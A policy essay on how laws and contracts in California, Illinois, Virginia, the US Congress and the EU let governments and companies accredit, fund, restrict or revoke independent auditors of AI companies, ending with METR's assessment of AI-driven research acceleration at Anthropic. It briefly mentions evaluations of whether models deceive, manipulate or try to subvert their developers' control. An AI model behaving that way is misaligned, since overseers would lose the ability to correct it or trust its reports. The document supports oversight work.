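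With so few auditors, revoking an accreditation would also not be a credible threat, much like expulsion from the Forum. Financial regulators have a similar problem with the four dominant audit firms, because few people want another collapse like Arthur Andersen's.

A supervisor could accredit auditors for particular tasks. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities, so SecureBio could assess biological risks without proving that it can audit a company's decision records. Several specialists could then do a full audit together. Applicants with a record of published work could receive provisional accreditation for two years, subject to an early inspection, and the supervisor could stagger the deadlines so that these auditors don't all join the queue in the same month.

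A supervisor should be much less flexible about conflicts of interest than about testing skill. An auditor can get better at testing models during a provisional period, but working for a company that pays it won't make it more independent. If the queue still grows too long, letting an auditor do a shorter check and say so prominently in the report would be safer than accrediting one that the company controls.

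### Protecting the supervisor

An AI oversight board modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would have the same weaknesses. Its directors would be as easy to dismiss, and a single agency could set its budget and review its findings in secret. Like the proposed clearinghouse for evaluators, it would also concentrate power in one body. The product certification chain is slower and more confusing, but an official who controls the accreditation body does not automatically control the certifiers or the people who monitor the market.

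Government approval of standards is the riskiest part of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. It would give the supervisor's rules legal weight, but a minister could quietly block an inconvenient standard by not acting on it, as British ministers did with the press law's costs incentive. To prevent this, a standard could take effect after 90 days unless the government publicly rejected it and gave reasons. The government should have no role in individual inspections. An auditor that disputes a finding should go to a court or an arbitrator, not to the agency that appoints the supervisor's board.

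Peer evaluation would add a check that the PCAOB lacks. National accreditation bodies already let foreign counterparts review their files, and supervisors of AI auditors in several countries could do the same. Every few years, a foreign team could compare a sample of the inspectors' original findings with the versions the board published. Its members' jobs would not depend on the government or industry of the country under review, so they could report unexplained differences with less to fear than the inspectors.

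## What the 2025 and 2026 AI laws let governments do to a verifier

In 2026 several legislatures began to decide who may verify AI companies' claims and who can revoke that right. California and Illinois passed laws, Virginia ordered a study, and members of Congress proposed a federal licence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already had rules for private certifiers. Illinois will require large AI companies to admit an auditor but will not license the auditors. California will make auditors register, but neither of its two new laws requires companies to hire one.

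### What SB 813 lets California do

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version analysed by the California Assembly would have created a separate commission to set standards for audits. Under the signed law, the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints, sets the criteria and designates the IVOs. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules, and no IVO exists yet.

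GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which requires an applicant to submit its qualifications, its proposed tests and methods, and supporting documents. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses. The text doesn't require the applicant to satisfy every point, so the agency could probably designate a verifier that does badly on one of them.

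The minimum criteria do not cover control by a rival AI company or by the state. A verifier would meet them even if the governor could dismiss its directors. The agency could address both kinds of control when it writes its own criteria.

An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make the payment depend on the result. It still has an incentive to give a false pass, because the company can hire someone else the next year. The limit to market rates could stop a company from rewarding a friendly verifier with an inflated fee, but so few firms do this work that the market rate is hard to determine.

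The agency's strongest power is to suspend or end a designation. The law lists six matters the agency must consider, and it could use any of them to punish a verifier for an unwelcome report unless it defines them narrowly.

| Ground for suspension | How an official could misuse it | A rule that would limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow appropriate standards | Pick the standard after seeing the report | Count only standards published before the audit began |
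| Material misrepresentation in an application, report or disclosure | Call a disputed finding a misrepresentation | Require proof that the IVO knew the statement was false |
| Conflicts of interest that impair independence | Enforce the rule only against critics | Publish every decision, including decisions to take no action |
| Inadequate documentation | Punish trivial gaps | Give the IVO time to correct them |
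| Conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question | Treat criticism of the state as bias | Exclude the content of published findings |
| Lapses in cybersecurity | Suspend an IVO over a minor breach | Require an outside expert's opinion that the breach was serious |

SB 813 does not guarantee an IVO a hearing before suspension. The agency should provide one, and the person presiding should not report to the governor.

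AI companies will have some influence over the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must report their findings to the legislature. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving suggestions, but they all gain from criteria that make audits easy. Consumer and labour groups are not guaranteed a place in the working groups, although the agency can consult them.

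Every IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It need not include findings about any company. Reporting to two branches of government is a useful safeguard because legislators could notice if the agency ignored a problem or began to harass an IVO.

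The IVO may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. SB 813 lets only the IVO redact, so neither the company nor the agency can use the law to censor the IVO's annual report.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Either side can show the court an audit that helps its case. If a good audit were a complete defence, companies would be willing to pay far more for a false pass.

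The law offers verifiers little protection from companies. It gives an IVO no right of access, and it states that no company has to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. California could therefore end up with well-qualified IVOs that the important companies ignore, much as Britain's national newspapers ignored the country's recognised press regulator.

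### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day, giving the same agency a power that will be harder to avoid. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

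That definition seems to leave out a team that only tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It may well include a team that checks whether a company followed its own release rule, because another California law requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If so, a team that lost its registration would lose the right to do those checks in California.

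Joining the register is easy, since an auditor pays a fee and submits a description of its services, its certifications, and the procedures it follows, and the law lists no grounds for refusing a complete application. Staying on the register could be harder, because any violation of the law is a ground for removal. The agency may also add professional standards on independence, competence and conduct, and an official who wanted to remove a troublesome auditor could start by writing a vague one.

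AB 1405 protects auditors better than SB 813 does, because the agency must give an auditor written notice of the reasons for removal and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest it. But the agency decides how the auditor can contest it. Accountants get extra protection, because the agency must refer violations by licensed accountants or accounting firms to the state's accountancy board, which then investigates. Nonprofits such as METR have no second regulator. A large accounting firm will therefore be harder for the state to intimidate than a small group of AI specialists.

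The rules on staff are mostly sensible. An auditor may not assess its own earlier work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in its audit. If these rules had applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to withdraw.

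An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Legislators removed that ban, so auditors can now do so immediately. Some credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, which suggests that removing the ban was a mistake. A ban on negotiating during the audit is easy to evade if both sides know that an offer will follow.

AB 1405 requires auditors to give the company a report that states any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. It doesn't require anyone to publish that report or send it to the state. This keeps officials away from the findings, but also lets the company keep an embarrassing audit private.

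Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct online, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. But employees of an AI company could misuse this system by filing dozens of complaints against an auditor they disliked, and the agency must keep each complaint for as long as the auditor stays registered and for ten years afterwards. The agency should publish how many complaints it upholds and penalise people who knowingly file false ones.

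Fees could matter more to a small verifier than any of this. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The signed law caps fees at the reasonable cost of administering the register. If 100 auditors split the estimated cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford that, but a nonprofit with five employees might leave the market. The agency should charge auditors in proportion to their income from audits.

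### Illinois requires audits but licenses no auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois is the third state to regulate frontier AI safety, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

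The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's main safety duties, which include following the developer's own published safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

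The senate's text entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. A company acting in bad faith could use these limits to slow an audit badly, but a legal right to see the documents is still much better than access only at the company's invitation.

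No state official designates, licenses or suspends the auditors, so a governor who dislikes an audit can't revoke the auditor's licence. An attorney general who thinks a company hired an incompetent or compromised auditor can sue the company, and a court decides. This law protects verifiers from the state better than any other American law passed so far.

The law gives auditors much less protection from the companies. The company chooses and pays the auditor, receives the report, redacts it, and has 30 days to publish the redacted version. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy. The company must describe and justify its redactions, but under the senate's text no official has a clear right to see the redacted passages. If the auditor thought a redaction was misleading, no other outsider might know, and a confidentiality agreement could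 prevent the auditor from saying so. A judge or a retired auditor could read the full report and settle disputes about redactions without giving ministers or officials any power over the report's conclusions.

The penalty for skipping an audit is also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. A thorough audit could cost more than the first fine, so fear of bad publicity will have to be the main reason companies comply.

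One clause could expose auditors by requiring the report to list everyone who worked on the audit. The permitted grounds for redaction do not clearly include those people's privacy. A foreign evaluator who needs an American visa might not want to be named in a published report, because the State Department has told consular staff to look for fact-checkers among visa applicants. The state could let auditors give the names to the attorney general and publish only each person's qualifications.

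The Illinois senate's text also charges each large developer a share of what the state spends on administering the act. With a fairly short amendment, legislators could stop companies from paying their own auditors directly, by extending that levy to the audits and having someone other than the company assign the auditors.

### Virginia's study

Virginia's bill as introduced, summarised by VPAP (2026), would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs. The head of that agency would also have appointed the board advising it on licensing and auditing them, which would have given one official influence over nearly every stage of a verifier's existence.

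The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instead directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative body, to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also consider a licensing scheme and which state agency could run it.

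The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) budgets $25,000 for the evaluation, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the simplest audit of a frontier developer. None of the questions in the act concerns how to protect a verifier from the agency that licenses it.

The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. In October, Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that Cliff Hayes, a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, predicted the state would regulate AI in 2027. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill early that year if the study works as intended. So Virginia still has time to add the safeguards that the original bill lacked, such as outside nominations to the advisory board and a right of appeal.

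### Proposals for a federal licence

CIO Dive reports that OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the main attempt to create such a requirement.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft released in June, would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO and give it sufficient access, and the IVO would report its audits to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ArcaMax reports that the audits would take place twice a year and that companies that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day. NetChoice, a technology industry group,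 generally supports the effort but objects to its "aggressive" audit requirements.

The access duty would protect verifiers from companies far better than California's voluntary system does. The danger comes from CAISI, which would issue the licences. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, and the appointment clause sets no fixed term. CAISI's first purpose in the draft is to ensure continued American leadership in AI, yet a verifier whose report held back a leading American model would depend on CAISI for its licence.

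The draft would also require verifiers to make a partly political judgment. An IVO would assess whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests can help estimate the risk, but they can't determine how many lives a medical advance would have to save to justify a small chance of a pandemic. A company or an official who disliked a harsh report could always argue that the IVO had undervalued the benefits. It would be safer for the IVO to report the evidence of risk and whether the safeguards work, and for elected officials to weigh the risk against the benefits.

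The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the same sponsors introduced one part of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it has not become law. In this version, an under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion, would have to undergo assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI both easily exceed that threshold.

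PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists two useful safeguards. The licences would come with conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would monitor whether the market has enough verifiers. The office could then warn legislators before strict licensing created a queue like the one European medical device makers faced.

Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers without fixing one testing method in law. It also welcomes the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This is a better ground for revocation than most, because it gives verifiers a reason to avoid approving models that later prove unsafe. But the government would decide whether an accident was the verifier's fault, and it could be lenient to a verifier that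 had approved a favoured company's model. Independent accident investigators should decide that instead.

The bill would give the government another reason to care about a verifier's findings. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating the order could bring a fine of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison. A verifier's report would be the obvious evidence for or against an order, so a secretary who wanted to stop a model, or to avoid having to stop one, would be tempted to pressure the verifier. The law should forbid anyone involved in emergency orders from taking part in licensing decisions.

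BillTrack50 summarises the bill as overriding state laws that impose new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reports. That would probably end the audit duty in Illinois. California's register might survive, because it places duties on auditors, not developers. Companies would welcome having one set of rules. But the only audits the law required would be those that a single federal official, whom the president can dismiss at will, had licensed verifiers to do. If the states keep their own audit duties, a verifier that has offended the federal government can still work under state law.

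Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

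The lack of a licence has an advantage, because the government has nothing to revoke. Illinois has no licence either. But a company could then choose the most lenient evaluator it could find. Congress could keep the advantage and reduce this risk by letting anyone verify AI claims but allowing a court to disqualify a verifier that broke listed rules on shareholdings, payment and control. Officials would have to prove a violation in public, and the verifier could keep working until they did.

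The White House has also obtained promises without legislation. Companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside evaluators. The pledge may help an evaluator gain access, but it does not create a legally enforceable right to it. A later administration could also let the accord lapse without asking Congress.

### The EU's two systems

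The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies, the same kind of private certifier that approves medical devices, to assess some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. SB 813 does not address the danger from competitors. Under the AI Act, a notified body also may not do consulting that would compromise its judgment, and its staff may not help design or sell the systems it examines.

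The act also spreads power over notified bodies among several governments. A national authority designates a body and can later suspend or withdraw the designation. The officials who assess an applicant can't also decide whether to designate it, and the European Commission and other member states can object. If the Commission finds that a body no longer meets the requirements and the national authority doesn't act, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself. These checks work better against a lenient government than a vindictive one, because other states can stop a country from designating a bad certifier but can't easily stop it from withdrawing a good certifier's designation.

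When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a high-risk biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority assesses it instead of a private notified body. The state therefore checks a system that it will use, which looks like a conflict of interest, but the act requires the assessing authority to be a data protection regulator or a body with similar guarantees of independence. The protection depends on how well each country respects those guarantees.

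The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the bodies have few certificates to issue for now. The duties that would bring them most of their work were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The EU moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT fall under a separate part of the act, and notified bodies do not certify them. Their developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Many developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that signed its safety chapter promised to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models.

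The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risk. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist, but a company could exploit it by offering so little time or access that nobody competent applied. The Commission should ask to see the terms offered and the names of those who declined.

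No government licenses the evaluators under the code, so companies have more influence over them than officials do. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer cannot lawfully shut these experts out, but the Commission chooses them and they work on its behalf. To protect their independence, the Commission could draw their names partly at random from a standing list and commit in advance to publishing their conclusions.

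### Government evaluators and private ones

A government could also do the testing itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI already do. They have found problems before releases, which is good evidence that public servants can do this work, although governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, because the necessary tests do not exist yet. The premise is largely right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. But private verifiers lack the tests too. Competition among them may produce better tests or ones that are easier to pass, depending on who chooses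 the verifier.

The European Commission can compel a company to cooperate with an evaluation, but the British and American institutes have relied on agreements with developers, much as METR has. Unlike METR, the institutes are part of governments that could regulate a company or buy its products, so a company may hesitate to offend them.

Governments have a clearer advantage where the evidence is secret. Their staff can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of biological weapons or foreign hacking groups, which a private verifier may never see. But secrecy can also hide what they find. If a government laboratory discovered that a model was very good at breaking into computers, an intelligence agency might want to use that ability before anyone fixed the model, and the public would have no way to learn that the two disagreed.

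Ministers can also change what a government evaluator is for. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute, founded under President Biden, into CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Neither change needed a vote in the legislature. Both institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and a narrower focus may have helped them. But an evaluator cannot promise to keep checking any particular claim if ministers can change its subject without a vote.

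The draft Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes. A later Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it alone, but could still choose its director.

CAISI's work on foreign models shows how easily national interest enters government evaluations. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Lutnick used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. The findings may be entirely correct, but a reader in Brazil or Indonesia would still want them checked by someone with no stake in selling American models, just as an American reader would want more than a Chinese government laboratory's opinion of Claude.

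Government institutes are therefore best used for tests that need classified knowledge. Private verifiers should check whether companies keep their promises and publish what they find, and neither should need the other's approval to report. The British institute already helps fund METR. This is harmless while the grant is small, but METR should not let it become a large share of its budget.

### Who controls the verifier in each scheme

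The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Directs" refers to whoever decides what the verifier examines and how.

| Scheme and status | Who grants the role | Who funds the work | Who directs it | Who can revoke the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813: takes effect January 2027, rules due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | The assessed company, at market rates | The IVO, with methods it disclosed to the agency | The agency |
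| California AB 1405: register and ban on unregistered audits by January 2029 | The same agency, which registers auditors | The audited company; auditors pay a registration fee | The auditor, under industry standards and any the agency adds | The agency, after notice and a chance to respond |
| Illinois SB 315: audits from January 2028 | The company, by hiring an auditor | The company | The auditor, within a scope set by law | No official; the company can hire someone else next year |
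| Virginia: study due November 2026, no scheme yet | State IT agency, under the original bill | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Great American AI Act: discussion draft | CAISI | The developer | The IVO, against the draft's test of benefits and risks | Presumably CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act: introduced July 2026 | An under secretary | Probably the developer | The IVO, against one public standard | The federal government |
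| Anthropic's bill: leaked October 2026, under revision | Nobody; no licence needed | Probably the developer | Probably the contract between evaluator and developer | No licensing official |
| EU notified bodies: rules in force, most work postponed | A national authority; others can object | The company seeking a certificate | The notified body, under the AI Act and technical standards | The national authority, or the Commission if it fails to act |
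| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, in use | The company that signed the code | Usually the company | The company and evaluator, within the code's terms | The company |
| UK AI Security Institute: operating | Ministers | The UK government | Ministers set its remit; staff design the tests | Ministers |
| US CAISI: operating | The Commerce Secretary | The US government | The Commerce Secretary sets its remit; staff design the tests | The Commerce Secretary, unless Congress puts it into law |

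## Securing access and the right to publish

From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to see an AI company's documents, and the European Commission can already demand access to a model. Nearly everyone else who checks AI companies' claims works under an agreement with the company that determines what they may examine and how much they may publish.

### The terms that decide whether a verifier can speak

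| Term | What it settles | How a company could use it to weaken a report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which claims, models and teams the verifier may examine | Leave out the riskiest internal model |
| Depth | Whether the verifier sees summaries, raw data or the model itself | Offer only summaries that its own staff wrote |
| Length | How long access lasts | End access before the verifier understands the systems |
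| Choice of questions | Who decides what to investigate | Pick questions with reassuring answers |
| Veto right | Whether the company can stop publication | Block the report, or threaten to |
| Redaction right | What the company can remove | Remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion |
| Right to disclose limits | Whether the verifier can tell readers about redactions and refusals | Forbid any mention of them, so that the report looks complete |
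| Delay | How long the company can hold a report back | Wait until after the model's release |
| Termination | Who can end the work, and for what reasons | End it when the findings turn bad |

A veto can change a report even if the company never uses it, because the verifier may drop a criticism it expects the company to block. A company that gives up its veto can still get much the same result by narrowing the scope of the review and redacting heavily. The right to disclose these limits is the easiest protection for a company to grant, since disclosing them reveals no secrets, and it helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

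### How METR's agreements changed in 2026

Some companies used to require METR to submit evaluation reports for their approval. METR dropped that condition for the public report on a pilot it ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry and showed the companies a draft a week before publication.

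METR acknowledged that this arrangement let any company withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part and left, and a company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave. METR also said that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note.

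METR also wrote that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It seldom pushed back on redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend or tie closely to its main conclusions. It stands by its findings and wants clearer disclosure standards in future. Few auditors admit this much about themselves, but later agreements should not copy one that allowed silent withdrawal.

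### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded staff on 15 October 2026. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares both sets of terms with those for METR's October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report.

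| | METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Anthropic's terms for embedded METR staff | OpenAI's agreements with four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Six people, with access close to an employee's | On-site work within an agreed scope |
| Length | A short review | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's September pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
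| Can the company stop publication? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it redact or delay? | It could block the review, but made no redactions | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Can the evaluator disclose the limits? | METR disclosed the veto | Yes, under METR's usual approach | Yes, at least for Apollo Research |

On 20 October, METR published the review that Anthropic could have vetoed, five days after Anthropic announced terms without a veto. Because the same two organisations can work under such different terms in the same month, each report should state its own terms at the top. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. They include Accenture, which Anthropic pays.

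The assessors at OpenAI have narrower assignments than METR's team at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to put six people inside OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing and internal use.

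In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

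A dispute over scope began less than three weeks later. Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might not be able to reach a finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

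The dispute shows why scope deserves as much attention as the veto. OpenAI does not need to suppress a report that contains little information. Apollo had at least negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Those rights probably made it easier to complain while there was still time to change the scope. Publishing the scope clause before the work starts would help even more, because outsiders could then judge which side had departed from it.

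### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The fullest test so far of what a verifier can say came on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. When a model helps build its successor, there is less time to check either one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026).

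Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. It also saw training metrics and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

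Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected, but could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. This shows that a company can still remove a question after the work has begun. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, so the change is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

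Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

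METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it was much less sure about the 80% figure. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic staff said AI made them about twelve times faster, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the results.

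In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

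METR's later estimate describes October and measures progress against a different period from the one in Anthropic's policy, so it does not prove the August statement false. On the 1.97 indicator, the public statement was true by a margin of 0.03. A verifier who checked only whether the statement was literally true would have passed it, and readers would not have learned that Anthropic was very close to its own threshold and unsure which side it was on. METR could point this out because it had seen the private report and controlled its own conclusions.

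### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

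Anyone reading METR's conclusions can use that list to see which ones have public support.

| Question | What readers can examine | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | The benchmark trend, METR's alternative estimates and the staff polls | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | METR's guess of about 80% and its judgment that training compute was not the cause | METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI, according to Cotra |
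| Could progress speed up further? | METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent this | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |

Outsiders can dispute METR's method for estimating speed, but the public evidence can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of two, because the published benchmark estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have little except METR's judgment to tell them how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

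METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Second opinions would be most valuable on ambiguous evidence like this, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from offering them. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, had not seen the unredacted report when she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

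News reports gave the public a much simpler account. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A verifier cannot control headlines, but it could briefly note beside each main number whether the evidence for it is public.

### Whether the evidence should be public

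Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. There is also a safety argument for them. If people fear that AI research is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would make the problem worse.

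Security gives companies another reason for caution. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality so that fewer employees know each secret (METR, 2026). These risks are a good reason to keep evidence on the company's premises but a weaker reason to cut it from a report, because a thief would target the files that the verifier stores.

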